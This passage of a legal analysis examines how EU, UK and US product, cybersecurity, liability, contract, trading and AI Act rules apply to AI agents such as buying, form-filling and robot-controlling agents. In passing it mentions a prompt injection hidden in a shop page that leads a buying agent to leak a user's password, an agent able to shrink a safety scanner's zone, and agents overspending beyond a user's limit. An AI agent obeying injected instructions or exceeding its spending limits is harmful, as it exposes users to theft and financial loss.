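The agent would also have trouble passing the assessment. Engineers often design a robot's safety functions to "performance level d", which allows on average less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. The robot tests above do not measure this rate, because a failed attempt to load a dishwasher is not a dangerous failure, but they give no reason to think that a language model comes close to it. Slow responses, which make a language model a poor choice for steering a car, are also a problem here, because an arm moving at one metre per second travels another metre for each second of delay.

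Some agents fall between these two cases. A developer might leave the scanner in place but give the agent a tool for changing the scanner's detection zone, so that the arm stops less often. The certified controls still determine when the arm stops for a person, but the agent can prevent them from stopping it. The control-system requirements forbid setting changes that could lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer should prevent the agent from changing the zone in a way that puts people at risk.

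### American workplace law

The United States has no general system for approving industrial machines before sale. Federal workplace law places the main duty on employers, who must keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. A separate rule requires guards against hazards such as moving parts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces both, has no standard for robots, so an employer's duty does not depend on whether a mechanical arm connected to an AI agent meets a definition of "robot".

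Voluntary standards provide much of the technical detail. The main American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, adopts the international ISO 10218, which covers both the robot and how an integrator installs it. OSHA can cite such standards as evidence that a hazard is recognised. An employer who replaces a certified scanner with a language model would therefore struggle to argue that the danger was unknown.

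The agent's developer usually has no duty under this law, because it does not employ the people who work near the arm. The tap-packing company would have to protect its workers in both of the cases above, whether or not the agent is a safety component. It would also have to report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation or hospital admission within 24 hours, regardless of whether a person, a fixed program or an agent was controlling the arm.

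## Is a software agent a "product" under safety and liability law?

In the European Union, an agent is a product for only some legal purposes. British product law generally covers software only when it is part of a physical item, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Even where an agent counts as a product, product law mainly protects health and property, so it usually doesn't help a user whose agent wastes their money when buying things for them.

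These laws apply based on whether something is a "product", not whether it is a robot or a machine. Lawyers traditionally distinguish products, such as kettles, from services, such as haircuts. A hosted agent resembles a product because its developer sells the same software to everybody, but it also resembles a service because the customer never gets a copy.

Three kinds of law use the word "product". Product safety rules apply before anyone is hurt and require companies to sell only safe products. Cybersecurity rules require manufacturers to protect their products against attackers. Product liability law lets people claim compensation after harm, often without proving that the manufacturer was careless. These laws define "product" differently partly because they have different purposes. For example, the EU's cybersecurity law for products leaves most hosted software to a separate law on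 cloud services. That distinction matters less for compensation, because a kitchen fire caused by software does the same damage wherever the software was running.

### Is software an "item"?

The EU's general safety law for consumer products is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation. It has applied since December 2024 and fills the gaps left by laws on particular products. It defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that consumers are meant or likely to use. The definition does not mention software.

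According to Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, the general consensus was at first that software mattered under the EU General Product Safety Regulation only as a component that affected the safety of a physical product. The European Commission's *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* instead treated standalone software as a product in itself. A year later, the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) added that the definition of "product" covers non-tangible items, including apps and chatbots.

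Neither document binds a court. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024) called the position controversial because the law does not expressly state it. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, questioned the inclusion of pure software given how the law was made.

The wording gives the Commission some support. Article 6, on how to assess a product's safety, mentions "non-embedded items" that are meant to determine or change how another product works. An app that controls an oven fits that description, which suggests that the drafters thought a program could be an item. But the passage is about the safety of the oven, and it would make sense even if the app were not a product in its own right. The Commission's reading still seems slightly better, because the phrase "any item" in the definition is very broad.

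A second problem for hosted agents is that the regulation excludes services. Most chatbots run on a company's servers, so the Commission's guidelines appear to accept that hosted software can be a product. But they do not explain how to distinguish such software from a service, and the developer of a buying agent could argue that the agent provides a service by helping people shop online, much as a human assistant would.

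If the agent is a product, its manufacturer must analyse its risks, keep technical documentation and recall it if it proves dangerous. Only risks to health and safety count. The Commission includes risks to mental health, such as a design that causes anxiety or poor sleep. Losing money does not make a product unsafe, so a buying agent that mistakenly spends €600 on oats is still a safe product unless the mistake also endangers someone. An agent that would order strong medicines for a child could be unsafe because the medicines might harm the child.

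The home-device agent fits the regulation better. EU electrical safety rules already apply to ovens, but the Commission's guidelines say that the general regulation still covers newer aspects of such devices, including self-learning capabilities, if the electrical safety rules do not. The oven's manufacturer must consider the effect of agents that customers can reasonably be expected to connect to it, and the agent's developer must consider the agent's effect on ovens. As under the machinery rules, a consumer who connects the two does not become a manufacturer.

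An agent sold only to factories for controlling robot arms is outside the regulation because consumers are not likely to use it. If hobbyists start buying it, the regulation may apply.

### Where the software runs

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to a "product with digital elements", which it defines as a software or hardware product "and its remote data processing solutions". This definition names software, so there is no need to decide whether software is an "item". However, it does not cover all software that people use over the internet.

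The European Commission approved guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, phone apps that users install and browser extensions are products with digital elements, but web applications that users reach only through a browser are not, unless they support the functions of another product. The March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear and referred to "download or remote access" as ways of making software available.

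The Act could therefore cover a company's buying agent when it is offered as an app but not when the same agent is offered as a website. If the app needs the company's server to work, the Act also covers the software on that server, but only if the company developed that software or is responsible for its development. If the company rents its language model from another firm, the model may legally be outside the product, even though it selects every purchase.

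This result is odd because the model is the part an attacker's hidden instructions would target. The company would still have to deal with that risk when it assesses the app's security.

An agent's status under the Act can depend on who supplies it. For example, the Act covers cloud functions that a smart lock's manufacturer provides for controlling the lock remotely, so a home-device agent from that manufacturer is probably part of the lock. An agent that the homeowner connects from another company's website probably is not, even though it sends the lock the same command. The Act also lists smart door locks and general-purpose smart-home assistants as important products that need stricter assessment, so a home-device agent sold as an installed assistant could itself count as an important product.

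Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess cybersecurity risks, build in protection and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a software update can count as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its cybersecurity risk. The manufacturer must then assess the product again. An update that gave a form-filling agent access to a front-door lock would very likely meet both conditions.

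### Reporting attacks, and accidents that look like attacks

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on sale. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

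- within 24 hours, an early warning;
- within 72 hours, a fuller notification;
- for a vulnerability, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available;
- for a severe incident, a final report within a month of the fuller notification.

ENISA opened its reporting platform on the day the duties began. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of a problem, so companies need to keep their own evidence of when they did.

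These duties cover some agent failures but not others. An "actively exploited vulnerability" requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it without the system owner's permission. If someone hides an instruction in a shop's page, and the installed buying agent follows it and sends them the user's password, that weakness is probably reportable. If the agent publishes the password by mistake, there is no malicious actor, but the event may still be a severe incident, because that category covers failures to protect sensitive data whatever their cause. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the manufacturer probably has nothing to report.

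Cybersecurity law can still apply to hosted agents. The Cyber Resilience Act's introductory text refers to a separate directive on network security, which covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies. The Act itself can also apply to a company because of what its agent produces. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that a coding agent may trigger if its code goes into a product with digital elements.

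### Europe's new liability rules name software

The revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, includes software in its definition of a product, which removes the doubt that the general safety regulation leaves. The definition also includes electricity and the digital files used to manufacture objects. Under the directive's introductory text, software is a product however it is supplied, so an agent that runs in the cloud is covered, as is one installed on a phone. The definition excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

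The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. OpenAI made its Dots agent more widely available in Europe a few days before that date, so the version users started with comes under older law. The 1985 directive covered movable things and electricity, and lawyers have long disputed whether that includes software on its own. A later update can bring an existing agent under the new directive, but only if the change is substantial enough for the law to treat the result as a new product.

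Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there would have to rely on the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the older law's wording allows.

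The directive compensates individuals for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

The claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. They must also show that the defect caused the damage. This could be very hard with a language model, because even its developer may not know why it took a particular action. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical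 complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The supplier of the underlying model may be liable too. The directive covers the manufacturer of a defective component if the main manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration, and components can be intangible. A rented model may therefore count as a component of a product in a compensation claim, even if it is not part of that product for cybersecurity purposes.

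### The buying agent's €600 of oats

Suppose a user sets a limit of €60 and the buying agent spends €600. The oats arrive in good condition, and the shop refuses to take them back. The user has lost €540, but nobody has been injured and no property has been damaged. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Under the directive's introductory text, such a loss does not by itself create liability.

The user could not claim the changed bank balance as corrupted data, because the bank's record accurately shows a payment that the agent made. To recover the loss, the user would have to rely on the contract with the agent's developer, consumer law or the rules on payments.

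Financial losses count if they result from one of the listed kinds of damage. If the user had asked for food without peanuts and had a severe reaction to what the agent ordered, the claim could include lost wages. The developer would probably reply that the user should have read the warning on the packet. That reply would be stronger if the user had unpacked the shopping than if the agent had ordered a meal that came without a label.

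Similarly, if the form-filling agent withdraws a claim for disability benefit, the lost payments are pure economic loss, however serious the consequences. If it deletes a folder of family photographs while looking for a payslip, the user may have a claim for destroyed data, though probably not for recovery costs if a free backup exists. The directive therefore compensates for lost photographs more readily than for lost income, which seems the wrong priority for many users.

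An oven fire started by the home-device agent is an easier case. If the fire spreads next door, the neighbour can claim for their damaged kitchen without having used the agent. The oven's owner may also be able to claim for the oven. The directive excludes damage to a product caused by a defective component that the product's manufacturer integrated or approved. An unrelated agent that the owner connected is probably not such a component.

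### Britain keeps to tangible items

The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production, so a program sold alone is not a product. Regulations under the Act can cover a product's intangible components, including software, so ministers could make rules about the software in a smart oven. An agent hosted by a separate company might count as a component of that oven, depending on how ministers wrote the rules. The Act mainly gives ministers powers and itself imposes few duties on manufacturers.

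The EU's general safety regulation continues to apply in Northern Ireland, so a developer could owe safety duties for a consumer agent in Belfast that it does not owe in Liverpool.

Britain's product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers "goods or electricity", as well as components of other products. Software inside a robot arm fits that wording fairly well. A downloaded program is a doubtful fit, and a hosted agent is more doubtful still. In 2018 the Court of Appeal held, in a case about commercial agents, that software supplied electronically was not "goods". The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite view in the same dispute in 2021. Neither ruling interpreted the 1987 Act, and a British judge applying it to a software agent will find good arguments on both sides.

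In 2025 the Law Commission began a review of product liability, including whether the 1987 Act suits digital products and artificial intelligence. Adding software to the Act's definition of a product would help someone whose home burned down because of an agent, but not the buyer of the oats, because the Act compensates people only for death, injury and damage to private property. To help the buyer, Parliament would also have to change the types of loss the Act covers.

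### American law: articles, ideas and apps

The US Consumer Product Safety Act covers "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for consumers' use. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The word "article" probably excludes a standalone agent. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital data sent over the internet. That ruling does not control the safety statute, but it gives software companies an obvious argument.

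Software that controls an oven could count as a component of the oven, at least if the oven's maker supplies it. The statute excludes motor vehicles and aircraft, which have their own regulators.

Liability law comes mostly from state courts, which also start from physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Courts applying that test to software have reached different conclusions.

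In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that an algorithm for advising judges about releasing defendants was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2023, the judge handling a large group of cases about social media considered the platforms' functions one by one, refusing to classify the platforms as a whole. She compared parental controls, for example, to childproof locks on medicine bottles.

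In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied similar reasoning to a language model in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's chatbot app, died by suicide. The judge let most of the claims proceed. He or she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the conversations. Garcia could also continue with a claim against Google as an alleged component maker.

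The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other families have made similar product claims, including the parents who sued in *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025.

The distinction in *Garcia* should make it easier to treat an agent as a product than to treat a chatbot as one. A company can defend a chatbot's words as expression, but placing an order or unlocking a door is a function, and a missing spending limit looks like an ordinary design defect. The developer could still argue that a hosted agent is a service.

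Even if a court agreed that the agent was a product, the user might not get their money back, because American law limits claims for purely economic loss. Since 2013, Florida has applied those limits only to product liability, so a user there who lost only money might do better to argue that the agent was a service.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings, and count financial injury as a harm. Under the bill, the buyer of the oats could have a claim if the missing limit was a defect. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

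### The six agents under these laws

The table assumes that each agent runs on its developer's servers, that people reach it through a browser, that the robot arm is in a factory, and that the new EU directive applies. The EU safety column follows the Commission's view that software is a product.

| Agent | EU product safety | EU Cyber Resilience Act | EU liability | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
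| Form-filling | Yes, for health risks only | No; yes as an installed app | Yes for deleted personal data, no for lost benefits | Probably not a product | Probably not an "article"; courts divided on liability |
| Buying | Yes, for health risks only | No; yes as an installed app | No for overspending; possible if a purchase injures someone | Probably not a product | As above; overspending usually not recoverable |
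| Home-device | Yes; the oven's maker must also consider it | Yes if the device's maker supplies it or it is an installed app | Yes for injury and damage to a home | The oven is a product; the agent perhaps as a component | The oven is covered; the agent perhaps as a component |
| Robot-controlling | No, if only for professional use | Yes if the robot's maker supplies it | Yes for an injured worker, no for the factory's equipment | The arm is a product; the agent perhaps as a component | Not a consumer product; injury claims possible |
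| Drone-flying | Only for risks that other EU rules leave out | Probably, if the maker supplies it and the drone has no aviation certificate | Yes for injury and private property | The drone is a product; the agent perhaps as a component | Safety statute excludes aircraft; injury claims possible |
| Car-driving | Only for risks that other EU rules leave out | Generally no, because vehicle rules apply | Yes for injury and private property | The car is a product; the agent perhaps as a component | Safety statute excludes cars; injury claims possible |

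## Which laws already cover software that acts without a body?

Contract law, financial regulation and the EU's AI Act all cover software that acts alone, and none of them requires it to have a body. Contract law has recognised such software since at least the 1990s. These laws differ far more in the duties they impose than in their definitions. Contract law mostly settles whether a deal binds the people behind the software. The AI Act covers almost every tool-using agent but applies its main duties only to certain uses. Some of the most detailed safety duties apply to software that trades shares.

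### Electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The definition requires no intelligence, so it covers a simple reordering program as well as a language model.

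The buying agent easily fits this definition when it works without human approval. The form-filling agent does too, because the Act covers dealings with government as well as business, provided both sides have agreed to deal electronically.

Under the Act's main rule on such software, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The official comments treat the program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. In one of their examples, a computer orders goods by itself when stock runs low, and the order counts as the computer owner's. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions, and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to fit them.

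The Act's closest equivalent to a safety duty is a rule on mistakes. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This gives shops a reason to show a confirmation page, but it doesn't help a user whose own agent spends $600 despite a $60 limit, because no individual made the error. The user would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps unless the shop knew or should have known something was wrong.

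Singapore's Court of Appeal applied that law to two trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led one program to sell to others at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority held that the trades were binding. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), the judges asked what the programmer knew or believed when writing the code. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have recognised a fundamental error.

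The majority's approach works poorly for a language model, because the developer did not write a rule about oats and may have had no belief about what the model would pay for them.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which a United Nations trade-law body wrote for countries to adopt, deals with this problem more directly. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions without a natural person necessarily reviewing them or intervening. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an action by the system counts as the action of the person who uses the system to carry it out. But the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

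Under that rule, the user would probably still have to pay for the oats, because the shop cannot see the spending limit and some customers buy in bulk. The user might not have to pay for 4,000 bags ordered to a one-bedroom flat, because the shop would have reason to suspect a mistake.

Both texts determine who bears a loss after it has happened. That may encourage users to choose careful agents, but only if they can tell which ones are careful. Neither text requires anyone to test an agent, limit what it can spend or report its failures.

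### Trading programs and ticket bots

EU financial law covers a similar kind of software and imposes much stricter duties. The MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in financial instruments where a computer algorithm, with limited or no human intervention, automatically determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to a trading venue.

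The test therefore depends on what the software decides. If a user tells an agent to buy 50 shares of one company immediately at a stated price, the agent may only be passing on an order. If the agent chooses when to buy and at what price, it is trading algorithmically.

An investment firm that trades in this way must tell its regulator and the trading venue. It must also test its systems, monitor them and prevent them from sending mistaken orders. A detailed EU regulation from 2017 explains how:

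- A designated manager approves each algorithm before use and before any substantial update.
- The firm tests it away from live markets and limits its first live trades.
- Automatic controls block orders that exceed a set price, value or volume.
- If a strategy runs more than a set number of times, the system stops until a designated employee restarts it.
- The firm can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, a feature known as a kill function.

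These rules reflect the losses that occurred when such controls were missing. In August 2012, software at the American firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, though nobody was physically hurt.

The buying agent lacks this limit on order value. A trading firm must have a control that blocks an oversized order whatever its algorithm decides, but a developer whose agent buys groceries has no such duty under this law, because groceries are not financial instruments. The law also regulates firms, not software. A company whose agent manages other people's portfolios is usually an investment firm and needs authorisation, but a private investor who lets an agent trade their own savings through an ordinary broker's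 app usually isn't one.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to get around a website's technical controls on how many tickets a person can buy or in what order. It applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. Despite its name, the Act does not define a bot, and a person who gets around the controls by hand also breaks it. A buying agent may lawfully buy two concert tickets for its user. If it opened 40 accounts to evade a limit of two, liability would depend on who had used it to do so, not on whether it was a robot.

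### Two definitions of artificial intelligence

The EU and US definitions of AI are much more general and do not require a body. Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Both definitions follow the sense-process-act pattern.

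| Step | EU AI Act | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Receives input | Uses inputs to perceive "real and virtual environments" |
| Process | Infers how to generate outputs | Turns what it perceives into models by automated analysis, and draws inferences from them |
| Act | Generates outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments" | Formulates options for information or action; its decisions influence real or virtual environments |

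The AI Act's introductory text explains that "machine-based" means only that AI systems run on machines, so the term does not require a body. The Act therefore avoids the doubt, present in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, about whether software on rented servers qualifies. An agent that places an order on a shop's website changes a virtual environment in any ordinary sense of the term.

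Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent meets every element of the EU definition. Its reference to varying autonomy covers both an agent that asks before each step and one that never does. They think lawmakers deliberately kept the wording broad because they wanted a definition based on function that would not need updating whenever AI designs changed.

The US definition also covers software agents, although it refers to perceiving real *and* virtual environments, and a form-filling agent perceives only virtual ones. A developer could argue that the agent therefore falls outside the definition, but the argument is weak because the same provision refers to influencing real *or* virtual environments.

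The word "infers" keeps the EU definition from covering all software. The AI Act's introductory text excludes systems that rely only on rules written by people, so a thermostat that just switches on the heating at 18 degrees is not covered.

A recommendation satisfies the action requirement in both definitions, so they cover a chatbot that suggests a brand of oats as well as an agent that buys them. The definitions cover tool-using agents but do not distinguish them from language models without tools. That distinction would matter more than any other in a law about the danger of unsupervised purchases or commands.

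The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent must receive input from its environment, process it and act on the result, for example by issuing function calls (also known as tool calls). This matches Calo's sense-think-act account of a robot, except that it doesn't require a mechanical object. However, the page is guidance, and it confirms that agents are not a separate category under the Act.

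Section 9401(3) imposes no duties on developers. Congress wrote it in 2020 for a law on coordinating federal AI research. It matters because other laws and government policies can use its definition, but each must set its own duties.

### Why coverage brings few duties

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Most of the Act's substantive duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight, and standards of accuracy and security, apply only to high-risk systems.

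A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first, through product law, covers regulated products that need outside assessment, and the safety components of those products. Since 2026, functions such as user assistance have not counted as safety components if their failure would endanger nobody. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Annex III does not depend on physical danger, so it matters more for agents that only work online.

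Whether the form-filling agent counts as high-risk depends on how it is used. Someone who asks it to complete a disability benefit claim is not using a high-risk system, but if a public authority uses the same model to evaluate who is eligible for the benefit, that system is high-risk. Either system could lose the claimant the same amount of money, the first by entering a wrong date and the second by misjudging the claim. The list is aimed at the power that institutions have over people, which is a real reason to treat the two differently, but it means that few duties apply to the claimant's own agent.

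Nannini and colleagues similarly classify a business agent that ranks job applicants as high-risk. They say an agent that processes invoices generally is not, unless it also evaluates people's creditworthiness. The table shows how the two routes apply to the six agents.

| Agent | In its ordinary role | A use that would be high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Form-filling | Not high-risk | Evaluating benefit claims for a public authority |
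| Buying | Not high-risk | Deciding whether individual shoppers are creditworthy |
| Home-device | Usually not high-risk | Acting as a safety component of a device that needs outside assessment |
| Robot-controlling | Depends mainly on machinery law | Monitoring and evaluating the workers beside the robot |
| Drone-flying | Depends mainly on aviation law | Identifying people in a crowd by their faces, where the law permits it |
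| Car-driving | Depends mainly on vehicle law | Few likely examples beyond the vehicle rules |

Some duties apply whatever the risk level. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, among other practices, so a developer could not lawfully build a buying agent that seriously harms elderly users by pressuring them into purchases. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must generally design it so that they know it is AI. A buying agent that emails a shop's staff should therefore identify itself as AI, but these duties do not require it to have a spending limit.

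Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that falls into this gap. Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and in late 2025 a version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The system set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, so it was an AI system by any reading of Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, but running a small shop is not on the Act's high-risk list. The losses were trivial in that case but would not be for a family business that gave an agent control of its bank account.

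Even high-risk status would not fully solve the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's accuracy requirement suits tasks with a clear right answer, such as image recognition, but many agents' tasks have none. They add that the Act assumes systems have fixed boundaries and stable risks. Nannini and colleagues go further, arguing that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. A developer who accepts this would have to build such an agent differently or keep it off the market for high-risk uses.

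### The Commission's draft guidelines

Intended purpose is the hardest part of the test for a general-purpose agent. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that wanted to avoid high-risk status could describe its agent as a general assistant.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. For example, a company that demonstrates its agent by having it rank job applicants could not avoid the duties for high-risk systems by forbidding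 recruitment in its terms.

Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as "much-needed clarity". It would also greatly expand the high-risk category, because a capable general agent can foreseeably do office work in most of the eight areas. A provider might object that failing to exclude a use is not the same as intending it. The Act's wording gives this objection some support, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

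The draft also addresses companies that divide a task among several systems. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that several AI systems count as one if they form part of a larger system and their outputs influence its decisions. The law firm gives the example of agents that provide data to a decision-making system. Enzai, which sells compliance software, quotes a passage extending this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as the linked parts together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

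Suppose an employer uses one agent to collect job applications, another to score them and a third to send rejections. The collecting agent might qualify on its own for an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but it would lose that exception under the draft because the combined system influences who gets the job. Britain takes a similar approach to self-driving cars, considering all the equipment that controls the vehicle, wherever it is.

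According to Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer would not take a system out of that category. Switching user approvals on or off would therefore not change an agent's status under the AI Act, though it might change its status under some robot definitions.

A customer can also take on the provider's duties by giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. If a housing office used an ordinary form-filling agent to assess benefit claims, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then help the new provider by supplying technical documents, disclosing known failures and giving targeted access for testing. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk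 use.

Consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, but no final version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but the amended Act gives it until August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### What applies now

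In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the main dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds the deadline for older models.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
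| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those on telling people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products and their safety components |

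An employer can therefore use an agent to rank applicants today without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, though other laws still apply. For example, EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone.

### Duties on the company behind the model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. The six agents share one model, so its provider has the same duties whether the model fills in a form or drives a car. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data.

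Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model, and according to its page on agents, autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

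A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it requires providers to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also test a model as people will use it, including as part of an agent with tools. Few other parts of EU law require anyone to test how a language model behaves over a long series of actions.

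The Commission has begun applying these duties on models to the leading developers, well before any high-risk duties on agents apply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had recently, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed in response.

The rules on systemic risk and high-risk uses would do little about an agent that overspends by €540 on oats. The loss is too small to count as a systemic risk because it does not threaten public safety across the EU, and buying groceries is not a high-risk use. A small developer that rents the model and adds a payment tool has neither set of duties, although it is the company best placed to add a spending limit.

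Supervision may also be split between the EU and national authorities. The EU's AI Office supervises an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise an agent built on another company's model, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had not yet appointed theirs.

### Laws and frameworks that name AI agents

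Governments have started to refer to AI agents by name, mostly in non-binding documents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, describes agents as systems that plan over several steps and use tools to reach a goal, which closely matches the tool-using agents discussed here. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access to data, require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and test and monitor the agent. A company that followed this advice would probably have stopped the order for oats, but the framework is voluntary.

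China's State Council named intelligent agents in an August 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and agents by 2027. It is industrial policy, as South Korea's robot law was at first, and it imposes no specific safety duties on agent developers.

In the United States, Delaware passed a resolution in July 2025 to develop a regulatory sandbox where companies can test agentic AI products under supervision. The resolution sets no general rules for agents already on sale.

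California has gone further with a law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not use the word "agent", but its definition of AI resembles the EU's and includes systems that influence "physical or virtual environments", so it covers all six agents. In California, neither a company in Air Canada's position nor the developer of an agent that unlocked the wrong door could use the software's independence as a defence. The law does not require developers to test anything, and a person who sues must still prove the rest of their case.

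## What goes wrong when a definition covers too much?

An overly broad definition does harm through the duties attached to it. Companies pay for safeguards that reduce no risk, or a court protects harmless users by reading the definition so narrowly that it also excludes what the law was meant to regulate. A broad definition matters much less if the law attaches few duties to low-risk systems.

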